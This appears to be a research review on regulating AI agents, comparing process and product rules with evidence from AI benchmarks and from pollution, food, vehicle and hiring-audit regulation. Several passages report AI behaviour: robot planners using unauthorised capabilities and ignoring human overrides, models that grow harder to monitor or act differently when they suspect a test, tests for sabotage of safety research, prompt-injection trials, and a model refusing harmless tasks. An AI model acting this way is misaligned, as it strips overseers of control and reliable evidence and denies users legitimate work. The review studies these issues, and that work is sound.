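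FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that a model should withstand and relies only on defences that some developers already use. This is close to a performance standard, and a government could adopt it for its own purchases. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum, not a certificate of security, because it tried only some attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort.

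### Measuring governability

*EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark for robots by Qin and colleagues, is meant to measure whether the people responsible for a system can control it, whereas a security test measures how the system copes with an attacker. The researchers ran 125 scenarios in a simulated household, 25 for each of five dimensions: using only permitted capabilities, coping with changing conditions, recovering from faults, handling software upgrades and obeying human intervention. About a fifth of the scenarios contain a dilemma, such as two rules that contradict each other, so that no robot can get a perfect score.

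Qin and colleagues compared four planners, the programs that choose a robot's actions. For the scenarios about permission, the second column gives the share of uses of the robot's capabilities that broke the rules.

| Planner | Unauthorised uses | Obeyed a human override | Tasks completed | Governance score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the task only | 34% | 0% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Writes its own code as it works | 34% | 40% | 88% | 0.64 |
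| Chooses actions it rates as feasible | 5% | 0% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Pursues the task, with a governance filter | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.94 |

The first three planners would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary benchmark. The third seldom broke a rule, although it doesn't represent whether an action is permitted. It gives low ratings to actions that weren't in its training, and these happened to include many of the forbidden ones. If its training had covered those actions, it might have taken them as often as the other planners did. A low number of violations is therefore weak evidence that anyone controls the robot.

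The task completion rate was 20 percentage points lower with the filter, but this gap overstates how much the filter hinders useful work. Nearly half of it comes from the scenarios in which a human intervenes, sometimes to tell the robot to stop. The planner that pursued only the task completed all 25 of these scenarios by ignoring the human. A robot that stops when told to will often leave its task unfinished, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

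The governance score also has weaknesses. It is the average of four parts, and all four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery from faults, so that part barely distinguishes them. The filter also contains a permission checker, an upgrade checker and a logger, which are roughly what the benchmark rewards. Qin and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by including planners modelled on other researchers' designs, but these were simplified imitations. The experiment is better evidence that governability and task success do not always go together than that this particular filter would work in a real home.

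The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures a narrower part of governability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a particular system. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before their release for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

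A company could follow the same review procedure for two years and catch fewer problems each year, because newer models reveal less of their reasoning in what they write. A check on the size of a payment doesn't weaken in this way because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning. This difference matters when choosing between duties on organisations and requirements for AI systems.

### How many tests are enough

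Ruling out rarer failures takes many more than the 3,000 tests that suffice for a rate of 0.1%. For an inspector to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials, the number of trials $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956.$$

She therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If she sees one failure, she needs about 47,000 in total to draw the same conclusion. Even then, an online shop that makes 50,000 refunds a week could have almost five failures every week.

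The experiments on agents were much smaller. The table applies the same formula to three of their perfect results.

| Trials without a failure | Example | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | CaMeL against the attack on private records | Up to 45% |
| 25 | The governance filter obeying a human override | Up to 11% |
| 949 | GPT-5.5 with CaMeL on the adapted AgentDojo | Up to 0.3% |
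| 30,000 | The inspector's target | Up to 0.01% |

All of these figures depend on the trials resembling real use, which is doubtful when attackers are involved. A benchmark tries each attack about equally often, but a criminal who finds one message that works will send it thousands of times. An agent that resists 99.9% of the messages in a test could then fail on most of the hostile messages it receives in a given week.

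### Models that suspect a test

Trials also don't show how a model behaves in real use if it can tell the two apart and acts differently. In 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting this affect its behaviour. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which the model treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without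 such an estimate, a regulator can't tell whether to discount a good test result slightly or almost entirely.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks on the adapted AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, so they report its results with and without the refusals.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish the simulation from real use.

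The result of testing the 200-euro limit doesn't depend on whether the model suspects a test, but an inspector might also want to know whether the agent can get around the limit. If she relies on the agent to look for a way, and it behaves well because it suspects a test, she may wrongly conclude that there isn't one. It would be safer for her to list the agent's tools and try each one herself.

### From benchmarks to workplaces

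Most of this evidence comes from simulated offices, banks and kitchens, where researchers wrote both the rules and the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary. Their figures therefore measure the benefits and drawbacks of fixing the plan in advance, but not those of labelling the data. A real shop would have to write such policies and decide, for example, whether a courier may see a customer's phone number. A mistake could leak data or stop deliveries.

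Peters-Gill and colleagues also removed 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because no agent could complete them as written, in some cases because the database had no data for the requested dates. This makes the comparison between defences cleaner, but it excludes impossible requests, which employees often make. An agent that invents the missing figures could do more damage than one that falls for a rare attack.

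Researchers have run few trials inside real organisations, so there is little evidence on how these limits work when staff have to work under them. Qin and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that a high governance score predicts fewer incidents in use, and propose comparing scores with incident rates over several years. Their benchmark also simulates the human supervisor. In one example, a robot looking for a mug asks permission to open a cabinet of fragile items, the simulated supervisor approves after 1.2 seconds, and the robot receives full marks for staying within its authority. It would receive the same marks if the supervisor approved every request without reading it.

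## Statistical studies of both kinds of rule in other industries

Nobody has followed rules for AI long enough for researchers to measure whether the rules reduce harm. Older industries have had similar rules for decades, and researchers have counted toxic releases, illnesses and deaths before and after those rules took effect.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. Suppose toxic releases fall by 40% in a state that passes a law and by 25% in states that don't. The *difference-in-differences* method attributes only the extra 15 percentage points to the law. It assumes that releases would have followed the same trend in both groups without the law.

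### Pollution planning laws

In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made manufacturing plants plan how to reduce toxic pollution. These laws were a fairly pure form of management-based regulation. They required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures, but did not prescribe the equipment or the size of the reduction.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed about 31,000 plants across the country and compared changes at those with and without a planning law. This comparison controlled for lasting differences between the plants, such as their size or type of product. Plants under a planning law cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and they more often changed their production to avoid creating waste. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because plants had used up the cheap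 improvements or because managers had stopped taking the plans seriously.

States that passed planning laws may also have had stricter inspectors or more worried residents, and the comparison can't fully separate these influences from the effect of the law. Another weakness is that plants report their own releases. A plant that uses more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year generally has to report it. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases can disappear from the data even though they have hardly changed. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

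### Hazard plans for juice

An FDA rule that began to apply in 2002 requires juice makers to plan for the hazards in their production, much as meat processors must. In *Economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) apply a difference-in-differences design to official records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. They estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

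The rule covered the whole country, so there were no unregulated states for comparison. The method therefore relies on illnesses from other foods as a guide to what would have happened with juice without the rule. Outbreaks from juice are also uncommon, so one large outbreak can dominate a year's count.

The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*. That is about $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented. The true cost per illness is probably lower, since most food poisoning is never officially recorded.

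The Mercatus Center criticises the rule and argues that pasteurisation, not hazard planning, solved the problem. This is a fair challenge, because the rule required juice makers both to have a plan and to use a treatment that reduces the most resistant dangerous microbe at least 100,000-fold. The treatment requirement is a performance standard, and pasteurisation is the obvious way to meet it. Minor and Parrett's estimate is therefore evidence for the rule as a whole, and can't show how much the planning contributed.

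### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The programme did not require any particular technology or level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006).

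King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the pollution code could demand little of firms. It required continuing reductions in waste, but a firm could choose the amount, and a scheme to save office paper might have qualified. Members assessed their own progress every year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

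King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether the programme worked. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, so a direct comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would have made the programme look bad even if it had helped.

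King and Lenox compared firms' rates of improvement, allowing for how dirty each firm was at the start, and found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. But when they compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. This stricter test had little data, because only firms that joined or left during the period provided evidence of what membership changed. The study is reasonably good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, and weak evidence that it slowed them down.

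After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to the firms outside it. Members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully or made the easy cuts earlier. The study covers only toxic emissions, so it does not show whether the programme reduced accidents.

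They conclude that such programmes probably need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They contrast them with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. In its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification.

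The plants in Bennear's study and the members of Responsible Care had similar duties, but only the plants were legally required to carry them out. That may explain why the results differ, though the two studies also used different measures and comparison groups.

### Certification to ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It sets out how an organisation should manage its effects on the environment but does not limit its emissions. An outside auditor certifies that the organisation complies.

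Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for past emissions and compliance records. Because facilities choose whether to seek a certificate, Potoski and Prakash also modelled that choice. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects more conscientious managers, but doesn't rule it out. If a new manager wants both a certificate and cleaner production, for example, emissions may fall even if the standard has no effect.

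The result is encouraging for standards like ISO/IEC 42001, though it concerns facilities that already faced legal limits on pollution. A management system may work better when a firm has a numerical limit to meet, and AI developers who adopt ISO/IEC 42001 often have no equivalent.

### Lives saved by vehicle standards

Most of the evidence on product requirements comes from cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requires new vehicles to have features such as seat belts and air bags, or to pass crash tests. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. By comparison, an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance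 claims* (2026).

Nobody can count deaths that didn't happen, so these figures come from a model. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards:

1. Steering columns that absorb energy reduce such deaths by 12.1%, which leaves 879.
2. Seat belts reduce the remainder by 42%, which leaves 510.
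3. Air bags reduce that by 25.3%, which leaves 381.

NHTSA's model runs this calculation backwards. It starts with the 381 deaths that the police recorded in modern cars, removes one technology at a time and estimates that 619 other drivers survived because of these technologies. The total excludes lives saved by better roads, better medical care and campaigns against drink-driving. An error in any of the percentages carries through to the total.

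Carmakers also install some features before the law requires them. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (2024), Simons, Blincoe and Kahane separate what carmakers did voluntarily from what the rules caused. They attribute 63% of the net benefits to the rules. For that share alone, they value the benefits at about $10.9 trillion and the costs at $586 billion. NHTSA published this study of its own rules, and the split depends on assumptions about what carmakers would have done without them. Even so, the benefits exceed the costs by so much that only very large errors in those assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

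Seat belts account for more than half of the lives that vehicle technologies saved in 2012, but their history complicates the case for product requirements. The lives saved each year by all these technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, an increase Kahane attributes to state laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Most cars already had belts, but many people weren't using them. Similarly, an AI agent's stop command does little good if the staff never use it.

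### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control works without the driver's cooperation. When a car starts to skid, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring it back under control. NHTSA has required this system in all new cars, light trucks and vans since September 2011.

To estimate its effect, NHTSA's researchers looked at models that had gone from not offering stability control to including it in every vehicle. They counted fatal crashes that it should influence, such as a single car running off the road. They also counted control crashes that it shouldn't influence, such as those in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. If $A$ is the number of the first kind and $C$ the number of control crashes, the effectiveness is

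$$E = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{with}}/C_{\text{with}}}{A_{\text{without}}/C_{\text{without}}}.$$

Suppose the older version of a car model had 100 fatal skids for every 100 control crashes, and the newer version had 62. Stability control would then have prevented 38% of fatal skids. If owners of the newer version drive more, both kinds of crash should rise and the ratio should stay the same. The method handles differences in caution less well, because a careful driver skids less often but may be hit while stationary as often as anyone else. Comparing versions of the same model helps, since their buyers are probably similar.

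NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) uses an effectiveness of 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks and vans. If $N$ people would have died without the technology, then $F = N(1-E)$ actually die, so the number saved is

$$N - F = \frac{F \times E}{1-E}.$$

In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes in cars that had stability control as standard. The formula gives an estimate of 857 lives saved by stability control in cars that year. With light trucks and vans included, the estimate rises to 1,949 lives for 2015 and 7,024 for 2011 to 2015.

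These numbers are quite sensitive to the estimate of effectiveness. NHTSA had earlier put it at 55% for cars, and with that figure the same 1,411 deaths would imply about 1,725 lives saved, twice as many. The total is conservative in other ways. It omits crashes between vehicles, and it omits cars sold with stability control as an optional extra because NHTSA couldn't tell which of them had it.

The total also includes vehicles that would have had stability control without the rule. In the 2008 model year, about 25% of new cars and 69% of new light trucks and vans already had it. By 2012 all new vehicles in these classes did. The rule probably affected cars most, because makers had been slower to add stability control to them. The estimate is strong evidence that stability control saves lives, but it overstates how many lives the mandate saved.

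### Who pays the inspector

Crash tests, emissions limits and audits of a firm's procedures are only useful if the people who do the measuring or auditing report the truth. In many industries the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, list ISO 14001 certification among the systems that rely on third-party auditors.

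They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Together with the state regulator, they took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the measurements.
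- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Random assignment solves the self-selection problem in the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001. Plants didn't choose their group, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had kept it. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Many auditors probably took no measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly.

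Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the system mattered more than the auditors' character.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear. Part of the average drop comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

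The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The reform also relied on a regulator that acted on reports of violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. More honest audits might achieve little where regulators don't punish violations.

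Gujarat's limits were precise numerical performance standards, yet the old audits were close to worthless. A testable requirement on an AI system could fail in the same way. If the online shop chose and paid its inspector, she might report that the refund agent refused a 201-euro refund when she had never requested one. Repeating a sample of her tests would be easier than repeating pollution readings, because a second inspector could run the same requests on the same version of the software and expect the same payments to fail. An interview with the shop's staff about how carefully they review refunds would be much harder to repeat.

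### Matching the rule to the hazard

The US National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries, such as pipelines and offshore oil, classifies rules by whether they require an action (a *means*) or a result (an *end*), and by whether they deal with one contributor to the harm (*micro*) or the harm as a whole (*macro*). Design standards, performance standards and management-based regulation are three of the four resulting types.

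| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Design standard, such as the signature check | Performance standard, such as the 200-euro limit |
| Macro | Management-based regulation | A duty to compensate anyone whom the agent harms |

Coglianese and Crum use the same scheme. They cite evidence from other industries to support management-based regulation for AI, and they classify the fixed rules they criticise as micro.

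According to the National Academies' report, which of the four is best depends on the hazard, the industry and the regulator's abilities. A micro rule suited stability control because engineers understood why cars skid and one device helped in nearly every model. The causes of toxic waste differ from factory to factory, so a planning law could lead to improvements that no regulator would have thought to require. But planning laws need firms that can analyse their own risks and inspectors who can recognise a poor analysis.

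Rare disasters are hard to regulate under any of these rules. A plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may be safe or merely lucky, so a regulator learns little from its record. The regulator has to judge the plant by its equipment and procedures, usually without good statistics on which of them prevent explosions.

### From cars and chemicals to AI

These studies suggest that both kinds of rule can work. Planning laws seem to have reduced pollution, and required technology has saved many lives. The studies don't establish which kind is better, because no study compared the two on the same hazard.

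Regulators in these industries knew what harm they wanted to prevent and could count it. The police record nearly every road death, along with the vehicle involved. Some harms from AI can also be counted, such as overpayments by a shop's agent. A regulator could introduce the 200-euro limit at randomly chosen shops first and compare losses. But nobody keeps a reliable count of customers whom a chatbot has misled, and a catastrophe caused by an advanced model might happen once or never.

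Comparison groups are also scarce for the most advanced AI. Bennear could compare regulated plants with thousands of plants in states without planning laws. California and New York passed their laws on AI developers at different times, but this is of little use for comparison because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and most of them operate in both states. If their safety improved after 2026, researchers would have almost no unregulated developers to compare them with.

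Cars also change little after they leave the factory, at least in the features that NHTSA studied. A stability control system sold in 2010 worked much the same way in 2015, so researchers could combine several years of crash data. A supplier might replace the model behind a refund agent several times a year, and each replacement would make the earlier incident data less relevant. AI systems also face attackers who look for ways around their defences, a problem that stability control doesn't have with skids. Evidence about a payment limit should stay relevant for longer than evidence about a model's behaviour, because the shop can keep the same checking software when it changes the model.

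## What audits and surveys show about AI companies' procedures

Researchers can already check whether organisations that develop or use AI do what the law requires or what they have promised. They can examine an organisation's *paperwork* (what it writes and publishes), the *conduct* of its staff, or the *outcomes* for the people affected. Most studies so far cover only paperwork, which outsiders can read without permission.

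### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

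The auditor's main figure is the *impact ratio*:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of one group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}.$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws may apply. The law therefore requires employers to measure and disclose bias without setting any standard for the tool.

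For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

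The researchers wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This is some of the little evidence that the law changed an employer's conduct, and a search for audit reports would not have found it.

The published audits are also weak evidence about outcomes. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result can make financial sense, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

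The study began less than four months after the law took effect, and its sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But public audits remained scarce a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

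### How the city enforced it

The state's chief auditor, the Comptroller, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

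DCWP relied mostly on complaints from the public, so the auditors tested how easily someone could complain. Of their calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to take her complaint to the employer she was supposedly complaining about. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

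The test calls were more informative than another search of websites because they measured the department's conduct. The review of the 32 companies still covered only paperwork, and nobody tested the hiring tools. The potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The city had drawn the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how many others should have published one and didn't.

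DCWP testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. The city's technology office could have helped, but DCWP made little use of it.

The law requires auditors to be independent, but employers choose and pay them, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there. Firms have also begun to automate auditing. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their company, Eticas, built to help employers comply with the law.

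### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting on the models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

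The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company had left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also don't develop many models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly suited them. The study's clearest finding is that the White House designed the commitments without any way to monitor whether companies kept them.

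### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered material up to June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

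| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index measures systems directly in its section on current harms, which includes models' results on safety benchmarks but also covers privacy, incidents and military use. Most of the other sections rely on what companies publish or say about their procedures. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify these claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

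The overall grades also depend on judgement, because the experts could weigh the indicators within a section however they liked. The institute does not publish their individual grades. A few indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute or sharing its aims, for example by answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still have excellent procedures. Such choices probably can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they may explain the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

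Separately from its grades, the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Requiring a company to follow a framework it wrote is much less useful if the company can remove the demanding parts before they apply.

### Quiet changes to safety frameworks

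In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without making the changes clear. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's explanation of its revisions. For the main analysis, Zhu tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened, removed or left unchanged.

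Suppose a developer removes from its framework a promise to have outsiders test for biological risks, and announces only that it has "updated external testing". Readers would learn that something had changed, but not what, or whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu's strict measure counts this as a silent change, while the lenient measure counts only changes that the announcement doesn't mention at all.

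Of the significant changes, 64% were silent by the strict measure (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% by the lenient one. About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%). Developers also altered the text of nine files without giving them new version numbers.

The 75% figure does not measure how much safety declined. Zhu gave a minor clause the same weight as a pledge to stop training, and counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, which reduced the count of silent changes, but no other person coded the rows independently.

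A company can easily show readers every change to the text of its framework by publishing a marked-up comparison with each revision. Anthropic has done this for its main framework since version 2.2. California's SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require a list of what changed.

Zhu compared documents with other documents. Checking whether staff follow them would require access to the company, and there seems to be no public review yet of whether developers comply with SB 53. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not directly require outside evaluation, so a developer could understate the risks of models it uses internally. The paper nevertheless argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published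 frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. That record offers some protection, but only if an incident or a whistleblower gives regulators evidence to compare it with.

### Whether people catch the errors

Many rules require a person to oversee an AI system. Whether this helps depends on the person noticing when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. People often accept bad advice from an algorithm, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong to do so.

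Newer experiments mostly show similar results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which was deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

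*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI was weaker than today's. If the pattern has held, human review now improves results in fewer tasks than it did then.

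Arithmetic makes oversight harder still when a system is usually right. Suppose a share $e$ of the refund agent's decisions are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share $d$ of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share $f$ of the right ones. Reviewing every decision reduces the number of errors only if

$$e \times d > (1-e) \times f.$$

The online shop's agent makes 50 errors in 50,000 refunds. A reviewer who corrects 80% of these errors prevents 40, but if she also reverses 1% of the correct refunds, she creates about 500 new ones. To prevent more errors than she creates, she would have to reverse fewer than about one in 1,250 correct refunds. She is much more likely to manage this if she has information the agent lacks, such as whether the lamp really came back broken.

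Green also argues that weak oversight can make things worse by making a bad system look acceptable. Military use may be an example. The index reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Under such a rule, a use is acceptable if a person made the decision, even if that person lacked the time or information to disagree with the system.

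Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this evidence to public review. A regulator could also test oversight directly, for example by having an inspector slip 100 false claims into the refund agent's queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The shop's duty to oversee its agent would then have a measurable result, much like the limit rule.

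### Simulated staff and a simulated lender

Reviewers who notice an error also need the power to correct it. Simons and Broniatowski studied this problem, but no real employees or lenders took part. GPT-5.5 played every member of staff, and a language model scored every answer.

They gave the model the NIST risk management framework and a role at a lender. The role was a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager or the person responsible for the AI system. It then had to use the framework to deal with one of three hard cases:

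- a loan refusal with a weak justification
- a possible disparity against a protected group
- staff who had come to rely too heavily on the tool

The lender used either a loan-risk model or a language-model assistant for its staff. There were five answers for each combination, 120 in all.

Every answer received full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into suitable tasks. Scores differed on whether this work would improve the lender's ability to govern the system, for example by getting a warning to someone who could act on it. All 30 answers from top executives met that standard, compared with 18 from line executives, six from middle managers and three from system owners.

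| Answers that met the full standard | Loan-risk model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The work improved governance | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The work would plausibly reduce risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

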